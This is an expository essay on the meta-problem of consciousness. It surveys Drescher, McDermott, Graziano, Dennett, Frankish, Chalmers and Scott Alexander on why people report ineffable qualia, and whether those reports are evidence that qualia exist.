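In his 2006 book *Good and Real*, the AI researcher Gary Drescher compared qualia with gensyms, Lisp symbols that a program can tell apart but can't look inside. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Gary Drescher* (2016) records his hypothesis that brains handle sensations similarly. The visual system does a lot of processing to distinguish red from green, but only the fact that they differ, and nothing about the firing patterns, reaches the parts of the brain that think and talk about sensations. A person who tries to describe red can therefore say only that it differs from green.

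Philosophers have usually connected the difficulty of describing qualia with a person's privileged access to their own mind, but Drescher connects it with a lack of access. A neuroscientist with good enough instruments could examine the pattern that the person cannot describe.

Colour representations can't be pure gensyms, because people know more about red and orange than that they differ. Drescher and the researcher Luke Muehlhauser discussed an extension in which the visual system also passes on some comparisons, such as how far apart two colours are. If we treat the three numbers a computer screen uses for each colour as a point in space, orange is 165 units from red and about 397 from blue.

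| What gets through | What the person could say about orange |
|---|---|
| Only whether two colours are the same | It isn't red, and it isn't blue |
| The distances as well | It is closer to red than to blue |
| All three numbers for each colour | It has as much red as possible, some green and no blue |

People seem to be closest to the middle row. The extension corrects a fault in Tomasik's colour program, whose codes recorded no resemblances between colours. But it probably doesn't go far enough, because orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, while the purest red doesn't look like a mixture of anything. Distances between colours would not produce this difference on their own, since red lies between orange and magenta just as orange lies between red and yellow.

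Drescher also wanted to explain why sensations seem to be conscious in themselves. He proposed that the brain contains a recorder, which he called the Cartesian Camcorder. A sensation or thought is unconscious when it first occurs. The recorder stores a summary of it in terms of concepts the person already has, and the person becomes conscious of the event when other parts of the brain replay that summary, whether almost at once or much later. The replaying is itself a mental event, so the brain can record and replay that too. If Drescher is right, nobody could catch a sensation being unconscious, just as a child who opens the fridge to see whether the light is on always finds that it is. To check whether a sensation is conscious, a person has to replay it, and replaying it makes it conscious.

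Drescher treats the badness of pain in much the same way. He suggests that people are built to avoid certain sensations and mistake this tendency for a quality of the sensations, which is why most think they avoid pain because it is bad in itself. He cites pain asymbolia, in which patients apparently receive normal pain signals but make no effort to avoid what causes them. This is some evidence that the signal and the urge to escape are separate, but it does not show what the signal is like for the patients. Drescher described his intuitions about which algorithms produce experience as pre-theoretical, and worried that neuroscience and AI were not yet advanced enough for a convincing model.

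### A program that says yes

The last part of Tomasik's program imitates the puzzlement that Drescher wanted to explain. After the program has printed that it sees red and thinks of firetrucks, it turns to whether seeing red feels like something, and why. It prints "yes" to the first question and, to the second, that this seems completely unexplained. Then it prints that it is off to read more David Chalmers. The program has no routine for examining the code behind the word "red", so it cannot find an answer.

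Tomasik suggests on the website Reducing Suffering that people are in a similar position. Someone who wonders whether peanuts have a distinctive nutty taste, or whether today's pain is worse than last week's, gets the answer "yes" from brain processes they can't observe. If they look for the real quale behind the answer, they only produce more judgements about qualia. Tomasik compares this to walking towards the end of a rainbow, which moves as the walker does.

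The program is weak evidence for this view because Tomasik wrote both the "yes" and the complaint that follows it. It shows only that a machine can print such sentences without any experience. We still need to explain why a system would come to say these things when nobody had written them for it. Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris made a start on this by building a small agent around a theorem prover, software that derives conclusions from premises. According to Chalmers, the agent produced simple reports that were structured like human reports about experience in some respects. In 2018 it was the only such model he knew of.

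### Robots that model themselves

McDermott's *A Computational Theory of Consciousness* describes a robot whose answers about colour would follow from its design. It has three colour filters that respond to light as human cones do, and it judges colours to be alike or different just as people do. Those judgements are the only information about colour that reaches its language system. It learns to call things "green" if they look similar to leaves.

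Suppose we show this robot a picture of a green house and ask how it knows the house is green. It can point to the house. If we press it, it can say that the house looks like other green things, but it can't say in what respect, because it has no access to the filters. As far as it can tell, green things share a property that is right in front of it and can't be analysed. McDermott thinks this property plays the same role for the robot as a quale does for a person.

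Designing the robot to report more about its internal states would only move the problem, because any system that can report on itself has to stop explaining at some point. If the robot could read the string of ones and zeros that stands for each colour, it could describe green in detail, but it could not explain how it tells a one from a zero. Ones would then seem to it to have an indescribable "one-ish" quality.

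These beliefs belong to the robot's self-model, the model it uses to predict its own behaviour. McDermott argues that a self-model has to contain some odd beliefs. A robot standing next to a lit bomb can't simply predict whether it will be destroyed, since that depends on whether it rolls away, which depends on the prediction. So it has to treat its own choices as open, and it will believe they are exempt from causal laws. It also has to treat some things, such as extreme heat, as bad in themselves, because it would never act if it could question every reason. It can learn that its picture of itself is only a model, but it can't stop using that model to think about itself.

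McDermott calls this condition virtual consciousness and claims that it is the same thing as real consciousness. He answers the objection that nothing in a computer's data is green by saying that a book about Godzilla doesn't have to be taller than a building. The data only have to support a belief in something green. He admits that his theory doesn't and couldn't explain why the light that means "stop" looks like *this* and the one that means "go" looks like *that*. He says it explains why people can't help believing in the two qualities, "and therefore why there is nothing else to explain". Critics can accept that the theory explains the belief without accepting that nothing else is left to explain.

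In the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, people simplify their own relation to what they see, rather than the colour itself, as McDermott's robot does. Attention is a complicated process in which the brain handles some signals more fully than others. Graziano proposes that the brain keeps a simplified model of this process, and that our idea of awareness comes from the model. Chalmers finds the general idea promising, but objects that Graziano hardly explains why the model should represent awareness as "ethereal" or nonphysical. Chalmers also doubts that the model is a model of attention, because people are inclined to think they are aware of everything they perceive, whether or not they attend to it.

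### Why beliefs don't seem mysterious

Drescher and Graziano both rely on the fact that people can't observe the workings of their own brains. The philosopher David Armstrong used the same fact in 1968, comparing it to a stage trick in which a cloth hides a woman's head. The audience doesn't see her head, so she looks headless. Armstrong thought that people likewise don't notice that their experiences are brain processes, so their experiences seem not to be brain processes.

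Chalmers objects that failing to see something rarely has this effect. If a tall man blocks our view of a woman's head, she doesn't look headless. Most people have no idea how their computers work, but computers don't seem nonphysical to them. His best example is the belief that Canberra is in Australia. People who hold it know at once that they do, without any access to the neurons involved, yet hardly anybody wonders how such a belief could be physical. So our failure to see how the brain works can't be the whole explanation.

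Drescher has a partial answer, since a gensym is simple as well as opaque. The belief about Canberra has parts that people can name, such as a city and a country, whereas red seems to have none. Chalmers discusses a related proposal by the philosopher Derk Pereboom, which starts from the colours of objects. The visual system benefits from marking which surfaces are alike but has no information about their physics, so it represents them as having simple qualities that perhaps nothing physical has. Introspection might keep track of mental states in the same way. But people usually accept calmly that tomatoes may lack the simple red they appear to have, and hardly anyone is as calm about the suggestion that pain lacks the quality it appears to have. Chalmers thinks the difference may come from a sense of being directly acquainted with our experiences, which would itself need an explanation.

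Papineau's explanation is that people go wrong because thinking about neurons doesn't feel like being in pain. This has its own problem, because thinking about a brother's preferences doesn't hurt either, yet nobody has trouble accepting "Pain is my brother's least favourite state".

The meta-problem is also awkward for Lewis. If "pain" means the state with a certain role, then asking why that state is painful should be no more puzzling than asking why the inventor of bifocals invented something. Chalmers concludes that if all mental words had such meanings, it would be hard to see why the hard problem ever bothered anyone. A follower of Lewis can reply that people often fail to recognise a correct definition of a word they use well. This is true, but it applies to words in general, so it doesn't explain why people are much more puzzled by pain than by "unlocked". The follower of Lewis therefore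 needs something like Drescher's or McDermott's account as well as the definition.

### Dennett and Frankish against qualia

Most of these proposals are compatible with the existence of qualia. They explain why people can't describe red, but what people can't describe might still be real. One needs a further argument to conclude that qualia don't exist.

Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, attacks the idea that qualia are indescribable, private, intrinsic (what they are apart from their relations to anything else) and directly known. As part of his case, he adapts Shoemaker's story of a person who wakes up to find that colours have changed. Suppose that grass seems to have turned red because a surgeon operated on the person's brain overnight. The surgeon might have switched signals in the optic nerve, which would presumably change the person's qualia. Or the surgeon might have altered only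 the links to memory, so that grass looks as it always did but the person misremembers how it used to look. The person would be equally astonished either way, and couldn't tell by introspection which operation the surgeon had done. So people can't know just by having qualia whether their qualia have changed.

This is a good argument against direct knowledge of how present experience compares with past experience, but a person who can't tell whether grass looked different yesterday may still know how it looks now. Dennett replies that experience is real and has properties, but that none of them are special in the ways philosophers have supposed. He thinks the ordinary idea of qualia is so confused that it is better to say there are none. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel disagrees. In *New Essay in Draft* (2016), he defines phenomenal consciousness by examples, saying that sensations, mental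 images, vivid emotions and dreams have it and that the release of growth hormone doesn't. This definition doesn't require experience to be private or indescribable, so Dennett's arguments against those features don't apply to it.

Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, addresses something closer to Schwitzgebel's target. He compares consciousness with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. If somebody seemed to have this power, scientists could revise physics to allow it, look for a known force that produced it, or look for the trick. With consciousness, dualists take the first approach, most physicalists take the second, and Frankish recommends the third. He thinks introspection gives people a partial and distorted picture of complicated physical states, which makes the states seem to have simple qualities. He uses "quasi-phenomenal redness"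 to name the physical property that has no felt quality of its own but typically makes people think they are experiencing the quality of red.

Another of his comparisons comes from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. The Penrose triangle is a drawing of a solid object that could not exist, but Richard Gregory built an ungainly wooden object that looks just like it from one angle. A brain state could likewise be unremarkable to a neuroscientist and seem magical to the person who has it.

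Many physicalists accept a weaker view, on which felt qualities exist but are not really private or indescribable. Frankish argues that this view is unstable. If felt qualities are just whatever causes people to believe in them, they are only quasi-phenomenal. If they are more than that, the physicalist has to say what more, and faces the hard problem again. Chalmers agrees that the weaker view doesn't help with the hard problem, because one can doubt that pain is private, intrinsic or nonphysical and still ask why being in pain is like anything at all.

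If "how red looks" means the state that causes certain beliefs and reports, it names quasi-phenomenal redness, and Lewis and Frankish hardly disagree. If it means a quality beyond any such causal role, then according to Frankish it names nothing, though people could go on using it. He imagines Lucy leaving a performance of *King Lear* and saying that Lear's anguish was heart-breaking. Nobody would correct her, even though there was no anguish on the stage. Chalmers grants that the choice between such positions is partly verbal. But he thinks the ordinary meaning of the phrase isn't a causal role, so anyone who keeps only the role is in effect an illusionist.

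### Whether believing in qualia is evidence for them

The main argument for illusionism is a debunking argument. If we can fully explain why people believe in flying saucers without mentioning any flying saucers, their belief is no reason to think that flying saucers exist. Chalmers states the version about consciousness as follows:

1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
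2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

Probability theory makes the idea more precise. Let Q be the claim that qualia exist and R the fact that people believe in them. According to Bayes's theorem,

P(Q | R) / P(not-Q | R) = [P(R | Q) / P(R | not-Q)] × [P(Q) / P(not-Q)].

The left side gives the odds that qualia exist after we take R into account, and the last fraction gives the odds before. If people would believe in qualia just as firmly whether or not they existed, then P(R | Q) equals P(R | not-Q), the middle fraction is 1, and R doesn't change the odds. This removes what looked like the best evidence for qualia, though it doesn't show that they don't exist. Illusionists then add that a theory without qualia is simpler.

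A realist, someone who thinks felt qualities (qualia) are real, can answer that when she looks at a tomato, her evidence is how the tomato looks to her (E), rather than the fact that she and other people believe something about it (R). If there are no qualia, nothing looks any way to her in the relevant sense, so P(E | not-Q) is zero and E proves that qualia exist. The illusionist replies that she doesn't have E, only a strong belief that she does. Bayes's theorem can't settle this disagreement, because people have to know what their evidence is before they can apply it.

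Chalmers develops the realist's answer by saying that we are acquainted with our experiences. On this view, the pain itself justifies our belief that we are in pain, and we don't infer the belief from some effect the pain has on us. The pain may even be part of the belief, in which case a zombie would not have quite the same belief. If this account is right, how brain processes led to the belief doesn't matter in the way the debunking argument assumes.

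Frankish thinks acquaintance can't do this. If a creature had real felt qualities but its mind didn't represent them, it couldn't think about them, remember them or mention them. So felt qualities can affect our beliefs only if our minds represent them. A representation can be mistaken, and we can't check this one by introspection, because introspection produced it. Even Levine, who regards acquaintance as the key to the whole subject, admits in *On the Meta-Problem* (2019) that it is unclear how acquaintance with the contents of experience could supply data for a theory.

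The realist can also question what "independent" means in the first premise. A physicist could explain why people believe there is a table in the room by describing particles, light and neurons, without using the word "table". That doesn't debunk the belief, because some of those particles make up the table and helped to cause the belief. An identity theorist can say the same about red. If the experience of red is the firing pattern N1, and N1 helps to cause people's beliefs about how red looks, then an explanation that includes N1 includes the experience under another name. The debunking argument is a much greater threat to dualists who think that experience has no effects, because they have to say that people believe in qualia for reasons unconnected with qualia and happen to be right. Chalmers admits some discomfort about this coincidence. He is attracted to views on which consciousness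 itself plays the causal role that physics describes only from the outside, though he concedes that no one has worked out how.

Chalmers's argument against illusionism is short. People sometimes feel pain; if illusionism is true, nobody does; so illusionism is false. The illusionist replies that the theory predicts people will find it unbelievable. Chalmers agrees, but says his evidence is the pain, not his disbelief. He also concedes that the illusionist's side is more interesting, and that he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist.

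James Tartaglia accepts a form of illusionism, but he has a different worry about the physicalist version. *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?* argues that it undermines the reasons people had for adopting their physical picture of the world. Scientists learned about brains by looking at them, and it would be odd if what they learned showed that nothing had ever looked any way to them. An illusionist can answer that observation only requires the eyes and brain to respond reliably to what is there, which a camera can do without any felt qualities.

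### Zombies that talk about red

In *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia*, the blogger Scott Alexander responds to an argument he attributes to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that people would be extraordinarily unlikely to talk about qualia if they had none. Alexander imagines zombies with human abilities but no experience, and tries to work out what they would say about a rose. He doesn't assume that they would talk about qualia, whereas philosophers' zombies do so by definition because they are physical duplicates of people.

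The zombies could not say that light had affected the rhodopsin in their eyes, since most people have never heard of rhodopsin. Nor would they say that their mouths had moved and produced the word "red", because people can tell speech from an involuntary movement. They would have to say that they had received visual information and could tell from it that the rose was red. This information must be very rich, because they could draw the rose from it. But the colours can't reach them as lists of numbers. A person shown a grid of such numbers for a tenth of a second could not say what it depicted, yet people recognise a rose in that time. So the colours must reach the zombies in a form they understand at once, without calculation. If they tried to describe this, they would talk about an immediate, irreducible sense of each colour. Alexander can't see how that differs from what people say about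 the redness of red.

One step in Alexander's argument doesn't follow. A computer can process millions of colour values in a tenth of a second, so the zombie's brain could use numbers too. The argument shows only that the part of the zombie that talks doesn't have to read them. That is still enough for the conclusion, and it makes Alexander's position similar to Drescher's and McDermott's.

Alexander isn't sure what to make of the result. If beings without experience would talk about qualia, then our talking about them doesn't show that experience has effects. This helps epiphenomenalists, who think experience has no effects, but it still leaves them with what he calls a baffling coincidence, that we both have qualia and say that we do. Illusionists seem to gain more, since they needed an explanation of the talk and now have one. But he thinks neither view explains why there seems to be someone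 there to appreciate the red.

Readers can accept every step of the post and still disagree about its significance, because the post describes only what happens between the rose and the word. Someone who already thinks that experience is separate from this process will conclude that the process can run without experience. The post looks like a reason to drop the idea of a separate experience to someone who already sees no need for one. An identity theorist can say that Alexander has been describing an experience of red all along and was wrong to call his speakers zombies.

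### What could tell the accounts apart

Some of the disagreements can be tested by experiment. If Drescher and McDermott are right, what people can say about a sensation depends on how much information reaches the parts of the brain that produce speech, and changing that should change what they say. In McDermott's mild example, people normally see a distant person as full-sized, but artists train themselves to notice how small the figure appears, so the limits of introspection can move. Under Graziano's theory, damage to the brain's model of attention should alter what people say about their awareness, even where attention itself still works fairly well.

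Engineers could also build these mechanisms into machines, without writing the answers in advance, and see whether the machines start to describe their sensations as inexplicable. If they did, that would support the proposed mechanism, but it would be poor evidence that the machines were conscious. Chalmers warns against using such reports as a test of consciousness, because Muehlhauser and Shlegeris's agent produced some of them and most people would think it too simple to be conscious.

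Chalmers also uses the meta-problem to test scientific theories of consciousness, since whatever makes us conscious ought to help explain why we say that we are. Global workspace theory does fairly well, because people can report only information that is widely available in the brain, though this doesn't explain why they find consciousness puzzling. Integrated information theory does worse. It implies that a computer simulation of a conscious system could make all the same reports with no integrated information at all, so integrated information seems to have little to do with the reports. Theories that only living tissue can be conscious face the same difficulty if a silicon copy would say the same things.

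A complete physical explanation of why people talk about qualia would count against dualists who think a nonphysical mind affects the brain in ways no mechanism could reproduce. If neuroscientists looked carefully and found that some of this talk had no physical cause, that would be a serious problem for every kind of physicalism. But illusionists, identity theorists and epiphenomenalists all expect the physical explanation to succeed, so its success can't help anyone choose between them.

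Philosophers disagree about how much a solution to the meta-problem would achieve. Frankish (2019) argues that once we have explained all our intuitions about experience, realists will find it very hard to justify continuing to believe in experience. Klein and Barron expect the interventions that resolve the hard problem to resolve the meta-problem too. White (2020) argues in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier* that work on the meta-problem will probably leave the hard problem as difficult as before.

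The accounts disagree about creatures that can see but have no model of their own seeing, as may be true of many animals. McDermott holds that a perception involves no sensation unless the creature's self-model represents that perception. Chalmers prefers the view that experience can occur without such a model. But a creature without the model has no beliefs about its own experience to report, so the usual way of finding out what someone experiences is unavailable in the case where the two theories differ.
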